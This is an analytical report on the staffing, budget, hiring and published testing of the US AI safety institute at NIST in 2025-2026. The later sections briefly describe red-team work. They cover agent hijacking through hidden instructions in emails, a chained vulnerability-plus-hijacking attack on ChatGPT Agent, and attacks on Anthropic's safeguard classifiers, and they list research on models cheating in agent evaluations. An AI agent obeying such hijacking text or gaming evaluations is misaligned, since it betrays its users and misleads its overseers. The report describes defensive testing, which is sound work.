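Twenty-two Democratic members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 2 April that plans for a reduction in force could themselves drive scientists out, and that hostility towards federal scientists had done so before at NOAA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Their letter, published in the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025), gave no figures for NIST. It did say that the deferred resignation program, under which federal employees resigned but stayed on full pay for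 some months, was already affecting the agency's capacity. Those resignations do not measure fear of dismissal, because a paid exit is attractive in itself.

The threat of job cuts remained after 3 March. According to the letter, the White House budget office had told Commerce to consider cutting as much as 20% of its staff, and recent reporting suggested that NIST's entire atomic spectroscopy group might be cut. The court orders offered little reassurance. AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) reported that Alsup considered reductions in force legal if properly conducted, and that some reinstated employees across the government doubted their jobs would last.

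Long-serving staff were also worried. In Fierce Sensors' *Man voted for Trump, then trashes treatment of federal workers*, a computer scientist with 15 years at NIST said he did not need the job but loved it and hoped to keep it. He would have been hard to replace, but he was still at NIST when he gave the interview, so it is not evidence that staff had left.

The three job offers made in December 2025 are the only direct evidence of whether dismissed NIST staff would return. Two of the three people declined, compared with eight of 40 at NOAA. Axios had said in March that dismissed science and technology workers might not return because private employers wanted them. The NIST refusals can't confirm that, because three people are too few, they were probably not technical staff, and they had had nine months to find other work.

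There is even less evidence for the institute itself. None of these accounts names a tester who left because of the February threat, and Christiano stayed, though some of his colleagues may have chosen to leave. Frazier's more modest point is that experts considering government work would have second thoughts about job security. This is plausible for the institute, which needed to recruit from companies that could pay much more.

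## How many technical people left by other routes, and could they be replaced?

Far more people left NIST by choice in 2025 than lost their jobs in the 73 dismissals of 3 March. The agency had about 420 fewer employees by May, and by early 2026 more than 700 had gone. These totals are weak evidence of the institute's own losses, because it was small and new and most of those who left worked elsewhere in NIST. The institute began a recruitment drive in December 2025, but at the end of September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring.

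### The ways out of NIST

Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the figure of 420 and attributed it to three voluntary programmes and the cuts to probationary staff. People who took deferred resignation stayed on full pay until 30 September, or until 31 December if eligible to retire. Early retirement let people draw a pension before the usual age, generally at 50 with 20 years of service or at any age with 25. Buyouts paid a lump sum of up to $25,000 to employees who agreed to leave and had worked for the government for at least three years.

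Some people also left without taking part in a departure programme. They resigned, retired at the normal age, or reached the end of a fixed-term appointment, as postdoctoral researchers do after a few years. Every research agency loses people in these ways each year and normally replaces them.

Few people at NIST seem to have left through the deferred resignation program, although it got the most publicity. According to APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026), an analysis of federal personnel data, the program accounted for only about 80 of NIST's more than 700 departures, compared with 63% of departures at NASA. Subtracting NIST's 73 dismissals as well leaves about 550 people who left by other routes. The true number may be lower, because the data might not yet include everyone who accepted a deferred resignation.

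The May figure of 420 departures includes 73 dismissals and 80 deferred resignations. That leaves about 270 people, and the only other routes Szakal named were early retirement and buyouts. Both favour long-serving employees, so NIST probably lost a larger share of its experience than of its staff.

But almost no one the institute had recruited from outside government qualified for those two routes. By spring 2025, recruits from universities and AI companies had at most eighteen months of federal service, too little for a buyout or an early pension. They could still take a deferred resignation or quit. So the offers that probably shrank NIST the most gave the institute's new specialists no reason to leave.

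Roughly 280 more people left between the spring of 2025 and early 2026. Some may have accepted a deferred resignation months earlier and left the payroll only in the autumn, but even if all 80 deferred resignations are included in that figure, about 200 other people left.

The share of NIST's workforce that left is less clear. APS News reported that the agency shrank by 15%, but the 700 who left were about 21% of the roughly 3,400 people Meyer had reported in February 2025. New hires explain little of the gap, because they made up no more than 2% of the workforce at the science agencies. The two percentages probably use different staff counts.

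Across the science agencies, the heaviest staff losses were in administration and in programme management and analysis. Losing these staff can slow technical work, because a testing team needs someone to process its job offers and buy its computing time.

According to the personnel data, no one left NIST through a reduction in force, or formal layoff, in 2025. Layoffs became a threat again during the government shutdown of October and November, when the Commerce, Energy and Health departments together issued about 1,300 layoff notices. A court blocked the notices, and a temporary funding law then kept them blocked until 13 February 2026.

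A shutdown also puts many federal employees on furlough, which is temporary unpaid leave. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff NIST sent home, or whether any kept working. The institute would have lost up to six weeks of testing to furloughs, but the employees would have returned once Congress restored funding.

### Losses in the computing laboratory

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) lost a larger share of its staff than the agency as a whole. ITL's director, Kevin Stine, told an advisory board in early 2026 that about 89 employees had left over the past year and 289 remained, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If ITL hired almost nobody in that time, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff.

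These figures almost certainly exclude the institute. It reports directly to NIST's director, and NIST presented the institute and the laboratory as separate efforts under different leaders in the AI slides it showed its advisory committee in March 2026.

The best-known departures were from the laboratory's Computer Security Division. In February 2025 it had 95 federal employees, more than any other NIST division, and 65 contractors and guest researchers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the division then lost more than 20% of its federal employees, or at least 19 people, to the deferred resignation program, early retirement and buyouts. The division's chief, Matthew Scholl, left on 30 April after two decades at NIST. Two group leaders, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo, and the cryptographer David Cooper also left.

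These departures matter a great deal for computer security but much less for AI testing. The division develops encryption standards, writes guidance on subjects such as access control and cloud computing, and manages the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Hall's testing group evaluated security products such as encryption modules, not AI models.

The cuts had their clearest effect on that product testing, though the delays there did not affect the institute. CyberScoop reported that NIST's last 30 encryption validations had taken an average of 348 days. The backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but David Hawes, who manages the programme, said it had fallen "in spite of the loss" of staff and would be shorter without those losses.

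The division's losses could affect the institute's work on standards. Under the White House's AI Action Plan, NIST, including the institute, is to help write security standards for AI data centres. NIST planned to base these on its existing cybersecurity guidance, so the experts who knew that guidance best would have been useful. But the institute did not need Scholl's division to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, because it has its own cyber team for that.

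The laboratory's AI specialists are a closer match. They work under Mark Przybocki, chief of its Information Access Division, and evaluate systems that generate text, images, video and code. They also run ARIA, a programme on the effects of AI in use. The institute's Applied Systems team also studies AI in real settings, so the specialists could probably help fill a gap there. They would be less suited to replacing a biologist who tests whether a model can help design a dangerous molecule.

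CyberScoop did not report how many of the 89 came from this group. Stine said critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would come first and get adequate resources. AI is in both categories, so its specialists may have fared better than the laboratory's average. But the encryption staff also work in an area he would count as a priority, and they still lost colleagues they needed.

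### Counting the institute's own people

Online estimates put the institute's staff at 20 to 30. The May 2026 blog post *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* gives the number as "roughly thirty", citing Federal News Network, which covers the federal workforce. That figure is plausible for an office with a budget of about $10 million a year, but it is unconfirmed.

The post's funding figures are also inconsistent. It says the institute has received about $30 million in total since 2024 and that Canada's and Singapore's institutes each got more than that in a single year, but it gives their annual funding as roughly 10 million Canadian dollars and 10 million Singapore dollars.

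Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one, without giving a number for either. It described the American institute as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Two people familiar with the American institute's work said it was still testing and researching the most advanced models, as it had under Biden. This would be unlikely if it had lost most of its testers.

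The article also listed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. If that listing was current, he left the post only a few weeks before he returned to the Alignment Research Center in August.

Other people may have left more quietly. In November 2026 ABC News described the institute as tiny and said it "has experienced departures", but gave no names or numbers. The same story covers the exits of two directors that year, so the phrase may refer mainly to them.

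Federal job titles don't help much in tracing the rest. NIST advertised one of the institute's testing jobs as "IT Specialist", a title the government also uses for people who run computer networks, so a count of departing IT specialists would include both.

An employee count can also leave out many of the people doing the work. An agency can borrow employees from other agencies (detailees), bring in people from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and use contractors and guest researchers. The Computer Security Division had about two such workers for every three federal employees. If the institute had the same mix, 30 employees would mean about 50 people at work. There is no public breakdown for the institute, so it could have lost employees while keeping the same number of testers, or lost outside help without any change in its employee count.

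Agency-wide figures cannot show how many left. Applying NIST's 15% loss to a staff of 30 gives four or five departures, and applying ITL's rate gives seven. But even if each of the 30 had a 15% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the number of departures could easily be anywhere from one to eight. Their chances were also very different from those of other NIST employees, because they were less likely to retire and more likely to get a lucrative offer from an AI company.

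The institute is also far too small for its losses to noticeably change the agency's total. If all 30 people had left, they would have made up only about 4% of NIST's 700 departures. The NIST figures are therefore compatible with the institute losing nobody or losing most of its testers.

If the estimate of 30 is right, the three senior officials in the White House transfer plan that Reuters reported are a tenth of the institute's staff.

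### Pay, rules and conflicts of interest

The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and the freeze still had no end date in March 2026, according to APS News. Exceptions were possible, and in December 2025 the institute advertised for an AI research scientist to design evaluations and study AI systems in real settings. But a team that needs an exception for each hire will replace people more slowly.

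Applying was also awkward. According to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, the vacancy opened on 4 December and closed on the 29th. The announcement on NIST's website is dated 19 December, so anyone who learned of the job there had ten days over Christmas to apply. Reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé, and applicants had to list the hours they worked in each earlier job to get credit for it. Filling in the institute's separate form for people interested in working there did not count as applying.

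Only US citizens could apply, which is a more serious limit. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and AI companies can hire them. The institute also requires its employees to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, though the San Francisco office lets it recruit people from the AI companies there without asking them to move across the country.

The advertised salary was $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure is the most an agency can pay under the government's ordinary pay scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has studied the AI institute's staffing needs, argued that the AI institute would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this to compete with industry.

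NIST has ways to offer more. IFP pointed to its special posts for senior scientists and technical experts, and to the "excepted service", which covers federal jobs outside the usual competitive hiring process. Pay for the special posts is also capped, at no more than $225,700 in 2025. These posts might persuade someone who already wants to work in government, but they cannot match what a leading AI company would pay the same person.

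The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged to a House committee in July 2026 that the government had difficulty recruiting in general, and even more difficulty recruiting testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", and said this would take more resources.

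Tours of duty make the pay gap easier to accept, because a researcher gives up a high salary for only a year or two, but they also guarantee turnover. So do assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which last up to two years and can be extended for two more. Someone who joined in 2024 for two years would have left in 2026 under any president. The institute loses that person's knowledge of its tests unless it finds and trains a successor in time.

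Conflicts of interest are harder to solve with money. The AI companies the institute recruits from often pay partly in shares, and federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. A recruit may therefore have to sell shares or stay out of tests of a former employer's models.

A large agency can assign someone else to those tests, but an office of 30 people may have only one or two specialists in a subject. Some conflicts of interest rule out even more work. Christiano, for example, was recused from all model evaluations.

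Political suspicion, reportedly the reason Collin Burns lost the directorship, also makes hiring harder. Candidates can learn from the legal conflict-of-interest rules what they would have to sell and which tests they would have to avoid, but no comparable rule covers which former employers the White House will accept.

Greater job security could also help. Transformer argued that a permanent legal basis, which the institute still lacks, might attract more talent. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide one.

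### Recruitment from December 2025

NIST issued an invitation to outside experts on 19 December 2025, after the AI Action Plan and on the same day as its notice about the research scientist job. The invitation was for software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists. NIST did not indicate that it was replacing anyone in particular. The plan had given the institute seventeen new tasks, so it would have needed more people even if nobody had left.

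The invitation was still open on 3 March 2026, when *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported on it.

By autumn the institute was no longer hiring employees. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes teams for agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, each listed as "not hiring at this time". The only opening was for research associates on the Applied Systems team, through a National Academies programme that takes applications in February and August.

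The statements may be older than the date suggests. The update came the day after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order and may have changed little beyond the wording.

The recruitment drive may have filled the teams' vacancies, but the institute was probably still not fully staffed for its work. In July, Kratsios was still saying that it needed more resources and that testing experts were hard to recruit. Lack of money is the more likely reason. FedScoop reported that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, which could pay for replacements but allowed little growth.

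It is not clear how many people the drive brought in, or whether the institute filled the research scientist post. If a tester leaves while the team is not hiring, the institute first has to reopen recruitment, and the December vacancy was open to applications for 25 days. Interviews and conflict-of-interest checks follow, as does a security clearance if the job involves classified tests. An AI company could release a new model before the replacement starts work.

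## Was the institute's budget cut?

Neither the Trump administration nor Congress cut the institute's regular budget. It stayed at about $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the administration asked for more than twice as much for 2027. The alarm in 2025 was about a proposal to cut $325 million from NIST as a whole, and Congress rejected most of that cut. The institute still probably had less to spend in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because a one-time $10 million award had ended. The award came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects.

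### Three different sums

In 2026 NIST had about $1.2 billion for its own programmes and buildings. Of that, $56 million was for AI, including $10 million or $11 million for the institute. Discussions of the institute's finances often confuse these three budgets. The institute accounts for less than 1% of NIST's budget, so even a large cut to NIST need not reduce the institute's funding.

NIST gets its regular funding through three accounts, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The laboratory account, formally called Scientific and Technical Research and Services, pays for NIST's research, including its AI work and the institute. The other two pay for manufacturing programmes and NIST's buildings.

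Amounts are in millions of dollars. The NIST and TMF figures come from Szakal's budget slides and NIST's yearly submissions to Congress. The institute's figures for 2024 to 2026 come from FedScoop's reporting. A dash means the submissions do not give the amount separately.

| Fiscal year | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, headline total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 832.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 |
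| NIST, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 832.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 |
| NIST laboratories, without earmarks | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| NIST's AI work | – | 51.0 | – | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| The institute | 10 | 10 | – | 10 | 27 |
| TMF money received | 5.7 | 4.3 | – | 0 | 0 |

### The 2026 request

The administration requested $832.0 million for NIST for 2026, 28% less than the agency had received for 2025. More than half of the reduction, $175 million, would have come from ending federal support for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small and medium-sized manufacturers and is unrelated to testing AI models. The other $150 million would have come from the laboratory account, cutting it by 17.5%.

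NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed cutting 556 positions from the laboratory programmes, some of them already vacant. About 420 employees had left NIST by May 2025, so the request may have been partly a plan not to replace them. NIST itself attributed lower expected spending on cybersecurity, health and infrastructure research in 2026 to "workforce changes in 2025". It also planned to reduce or end research on firearm forensics, environmental measurement and atomic spectroscopy, whose research group members of Congress had worried about in April.

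NIST said it would continue to invest in AI, among other priorities. But the submission requests no increase for any NIST programme, and its description of the laboratory account does not mention the institute. In May 2025, Axios reported that the administration's shorter budget outline did not appear to address the institute either. The administration had therefore proposed neither to cut the institute's money nor to protect it. If Congress had agreed to the request, NIST's managers would have had to decide whether the institute should bear a share of the laboratory cut. A share proportional to the institute's size would have been about $1.8 million.

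The size of the proposed cut depends on the year used for comparison. The submission gives a decrease of about $628 million because it compares the request with 2024, when NIST's total included $303 million for projects that individual members of Congress had chosen. The 2025 budget contained no such projects, so the same request is $325 million below that year's total.

Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. Trump signed the 2026 appropriations on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The manufacturing partnership kept its $175 million. NIST's laboratories got $843.9 million, $13.3 million or 1.5% less than the year before. Their funding fell by more under Biden, from $890.5 million in 2023 to $857.2 million in 2024.

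The small 2026 budget cut did not affect NIST's AI work. Szakal's slides from March 2026 list critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, among the areas NIST would protect while spreading the cut across the others. Funding for AI rose by $5 million that year.

### Why the $1.85 billion total misleads

NIST's total budget rose by 60% in 2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million, although funding for its laboratories fell. The difference comes from earmarks, sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, usually in their own states. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) explains that Congress often puts earmarks in NIST's budget. The money passes through NIST to outside recipients such as the University of Kansas Cancer Center, and NIST cannot use it to hire AI testers.

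Earmarks made up $663.2 million of the 2026 total, more than a third. Excluding them, NIST's budget grew by $26.9 million, or 2.3%. Repairs and maintenance of NIST's own buildings got an extra $40.2 million, more than the entire increase.

In its summary of the final bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee celebrated the rejection of the proposed $150 million research cut and described $1.25 billion of NIST's funding as a way to spur research advances in fields such as AI. Congress did reject the cut, but the $1.25 billion included $405.3 million in earmarks, so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that NIST's own research budget had grown by almost half.

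Earmarks have the opposite effect on the next year's comparison, making the proposed cut look larger. The administration's 2027 request is $993 million below the 2026 headline total, a drop of more than half, but APS News calculated that the cut to NIST's own programmes is $331 million, or 28%, almost the same as the cut proposed a year earlier. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) leaves earmarks out of its tracker unless otherwise noted, which is the better way to follow the agency's resources from year to year.

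### The institute's share of the AI money

In 2025 the institute's funding depended on how NIST divided its laboratory account. Congress had passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that largely extends the previous year's funding, and NIST then drew up a spending plan for review by the Commerce Department, the White House budget office and Congress. Szakal's June 2025 slides include a plan to spend $10.0 million of the laboratories' base funding on AI. That matches the institute's usual allocation, but the slides do not mention the institute, and the work they list also includes standards and general AI research. The $10.0 million was only part of NIST's AI funding, which totaled $51.0 million that year.

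For 2026, Congress did name the institute. The statement accompanying the appropriations agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to" $10 million was to expand that work through the institute. The $10 million was a maximum with no minimum, so NIST could have given the institute $5 million and still followed the instruction.

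NIST does not seem to have used that freedom to give the institute less money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the institute's existing base at $11 million, $1 million more than Congress had named. It also puts NIST's AI funding for 2026 at $56 million, again $1 million more than Congress had named. NIST may have added $1 million to its AI budget and given it to the institute, but the submission does not explain either difference. News reports have continued to use the $10 million figure for the institute.

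Although its AI budget was intact, NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million in fiscal 2025. That was 75%, compared with 97% of its quantum funding and 98% of its biotechnology funding. Work that the remaining AI money could have paid for in 2025 had to wait, but the money was not lost, since NIST planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, $14.0 million more than Congress had provided for that year.

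NIST gives no reason for the delay. In June 2025, more than eight months into the fiscal year, Szakal's timeline still marked the date of congressional approval for the spending plan as an estimate, so some of the money may have arrived too late to use. Late approval can't be the whole explanation, because NIST managed to commit the new money for quantum research in the same plan. The hiring freeze and the departures of 2025 could have affected AI more than other fields, especially if NIST had been counting on new recruits.

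It is also unclear whether the unspent money belonged to the institute or to the Information Technology Laboratory's AI programme. The staffing figures in the submission do not resolve this. NIST reports 81 positions and 67 full-time equivalents for all its AI work in 2025, but the ratio between the two is almost identical for quantum and biotechnology, so NIST probably estimated these numbers with a formula instead of counting the people in each programme.

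### The end of the TMF award

The TMF award equaled a year of the institute's regular funding. NIST's budget submissions don't name the fund, but they list transfers "for IT modernization" of $5.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the TMF. The transfers total $10.0 million, the same amount as the award, so they are almost certainly the award payments.

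NIST's tables show that the first $5.7 million was still unspent at the end of September 2024, so the institute could have used the whole award in fiscal 2025, on top of its regular $10 million. If it did, it had about $20 million that year and half as much the next. If it spread the spending over a longer period, the drop in its funding was smaller and came later. In either case, the loss of this money was much larger than any cut Congress or the administration made to the institute's regular allocation.

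The award was a fixed sum that NIST had begun to receive under Biden, so it would have run out under any president. The administration could have asked Congress to replace the money in the 2026 budget, but it requested no increases for NIST.

How much testing capacity the institute lost once the award was gone depends on what it had bought with the money. Computers and testing software would still be useful in 2026. But the institute would have to pay from its regular budget for rented computing power, which testers need to run a model through thousands of attempts at a task.

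It is unclear when NIST must repay the award, or how much of it. The laboratory account shows no transfers to other accounts in 2025, 2026 or the 2027 request, so NIST either has not begun repayment or is treating it as an ordinary expense. Repayment could strain such a small office. Repaying the full $10 million over five years, for example, would cost $2 million a year, about a fifth of the institute's regular allocation.

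### What flat funding cost

An allocation that stays at $10 million buys a little less each year. In its 2027 budget submission, NIST estimates that its laboratories would need $14.3 million more, or about 1.7%, just to continue the same work. The largest items are health insurance, general price increases and charges for services shared across the Commerce Department. The estimate is probably low because it includes no pay rise for 2027.

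At that rate, a year of flat funding costs the institute about $170,000, almost exactly the salary NIST budgets for one senior AI scientist. Two years of it, from 2024 to 2026, would have cost roughly $340,000, or 3% of the institute's allocation. That loss would be noticeable in an office of about 30 people, but it is much smaller than the loss from the end of the TMF award.

The laboratories around the institute fared worse, with funding falling 5% between 2023 and 2026 before accounting for rising costs. If costs rose by 1.7% a year, the laboratories lost about a tenth of their purchasing power. Some of that loss indirectly affects the institute when it needs help from NIST's cybersecurity or biology specialists.

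The phrase "budget losses" fits NIST better than the institute. NIST's laboratories had slightly less money in 2026 than in 2025, but the large cut that the phrase usually refers to never took effect. The institute's losses came from rising costs and an award that nobody replaced.

### The 2027 request

For 2027 the administration again proposed a large cut to NIST, but this time it proposed more money for the institute. The request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million and again end support for the manufacturing partnership. AI is the only programme in the NIST request that would get an increase beyond inflation, and all $16 million of that increase would go to the institute.

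Sources give two different totals for the institute's budget. NIST's submission adds the $16 million to the existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Szakal's slides from June 2026 show an increase of $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The difference probably comes from a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, which brings the total increase in AI funding to $17.0 million. The slides seem to credit that whole increase to the institute. The better figure is $27 million, because most of NIST's AI budget belongs to other programmes.

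NIST wanted $11 million of the increase to rapidly test American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

The request includes 34 new positions, which would roughly double the institute's staff if current estimates of about 30 are right. Most are for scientists and engineers, including five who would design evaluations and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 for most of the new staff and $169,000 for the most senior researchers, well below the top of the range it had advertised in December 2025. Salaries and benefits would take less than a third of the new money in the first year, partly because NIST assumed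 the positions would be vacant a quarter of the time. Much of the rest would go to equipment, research contracts and other services.

The institute would grow while NIST as a whole shrank. NIST's biotechnology programme would lose 35% of its funding and its quantum programme 32%. Under the plan, no one in those two programmes would lose their job, because NIST would cut contracts, grants, supplies and equipment. But biologists with no money for experiments would be less able to help the institute check whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory.

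### What Congress has done so far

Congress has not yet passed the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on 13 May 2026 in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The bill would keep the manufacturing partnership but give the laboratories $725.4 million before earmarks, slightly less than the administration requested. The committee's Democrats put the cut from 2026 at $119 million. If the House funded the institute's full increase from the $725.4 million, the other laboratory programmes would lose more than the administration proposed.

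The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft bills on 12 November, six months after the House (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Its summary of the relevant bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. The House bill provides $1,025.2 million without earmarks, but it is unclear whether the Senate figure includes them, so the two may not be comparable. Neither the Senate summary nor Szakal's breakdown of the House bill gives an amount for the institute.

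In June, the House science committee approved a bill that would give the institute a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets how much Congress may provide, so the institute would receive nothing extra until an appropriations bill supplied the money.

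The authorised $20 million is twice the institute's regular allocation but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher amount and promised to work on it with the bill's sponsors. In the reported debate, members disagreed about how much to increase the institute's funding, and nobody argued for a cut.

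Meanwhile, the government is running on another continuing resolution, which the House approved on 1 September 2026 to keep agencies open until 11 December (Marcia Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Negotiators still had no deal in early December (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). They also have to settle how far to restrict the administration's ability to delay or redirect science funding (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). A continuing resolution normally holds agencies to the previous year's level and does not fund planned expansions. If Congress extends it for the whole year, as it did in fiscal 2025, the institute will probably stay at about $10 million despite the administration's request.

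## What did the institute test and publish after the losses?

The institute kept testing AI models through 2025 and 2026 but published only a small part of the work. Since February 2025 it has released five model evaluations, all of Chinese models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the official count. It published no test results for about eight months after January 2025, and it stopped publishing again in summer 2026, after the White House reportedly ordered a pause.

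### The record since February 2025

The institute published under the name CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. This section lists its main output by date, with the company security tests under the month they became public.

| Date | Kind | Output |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Agreement | Joint research with Scale AI |
| September 2025 | Joint testing | Security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic |
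| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 |
| December 2025 | Methods research | Models cheating in agent evaluations |
| 12 December 2025 | Evaluation | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| January 2026 | Standards | Request for information on agent security |
| February 2026 | Standards | AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| By 27 March 2026 | Guidance and methods | AI 800-2 (draft), AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 |
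| By 27 March 2026 | Agreement | General Services Administration |
| By 1 May 2026 | Agreement | OpenMined |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 5 May 2026 | Agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 17 July 2026 | Evaluation | GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July 2026 | Evaluation, with UK AISI | Kimi K3, hacking skills only |
| 28 October 2026 | Methods research | DualChem, published by Scale AI |

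### Eight months of silence

In January 2025 the institute published a technical post on agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take control of an AI agent. The next item on NIST's list of the institute's news is dated 25 September. About nine months passed between the joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and the next model evaluation, the DeepSeek report.

The list omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it could also be missing a minor publication from spring 2025. It is less likely to be missing an evaluation report from those months, because NIST mentioned none when it described the institute's testing to its advisory committee in March 2026.

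The only thing the institute is known to have announced early in the gap was an agreement allowing it to do research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The agreement's first product took about twenty months, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The institute kept testing models while it published nothing, though the testing was not public at the time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes pre-release tests of the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August, so the institute was testing models within three months of the March dismissals at NIST.

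### Security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, both companies described the work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers a July test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access let the institute's testers learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version.

The institute's team found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities and at first thought that an attacker could not use them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack on the AI agent, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of being told. A fixed set of test questions would not have revealed the attack. Finding it required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI agents, which OpenAI credited the team with having.

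UK AISI did the biological safeguard tests that OpenAI described. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, its staff met the company about once a week, found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and described them in detail. OpenAI did not describe similar work by the American institute, but it said the institute had been evaluating the company's models for more than a year on their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

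Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic gave the testers models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, as well as internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The teams were in contact every day at critical times. One attack the testers developed led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only fixing the specific flaw.

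Anthropic credited most of the findings to government testers without specifying their country, so the American share is unclear. CAISI (2025) confirmed on 25 September that it had done the work for both companies in partnership with UK AISI.

### Five reports on Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the institute to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate. The institute published its first such report ten weeks later. These reports include American models for comparison, but the institute has not published a report devoted to an American model since its evaluation of o1.

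| Model | Released | Report published | Days | Capability tests | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and two older models | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 40 | 13 benchmarks | Hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, cost, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | 8 benchmarks | Censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 1 May 2026 | – | 9 benchmarks | Cost |
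| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | 9 benchmarks | Hijacking, jailbreaks, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | 1 benchmark and 1 simulated network | Safeguards |

The institute tested V4 Pro in April 2026 but did not give the model's release date. The day count for the September 2025 DeepSeek report starts from the release of V3.1, the newest of the three models. R1 had been out for eight months by the time of the report.

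That report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was the broadest of the five. It covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones across 19 benchmarks, including private tests that the institute had built with universities and other federal agencies. The institute found that DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones in performance, cost and security. Few offices could have assembled such a range of tests in the ten weeks since the Action Plan, so the institute probably built much of this before July, during the months when it published nothing.

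The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation took less work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model as open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. CAISI compared its abilities with six models, all from the September report, so the testers could probably reuse most of the earlier scores. They also expanded their set of questions on Chinese censorship and asked them in four languages. The institute judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

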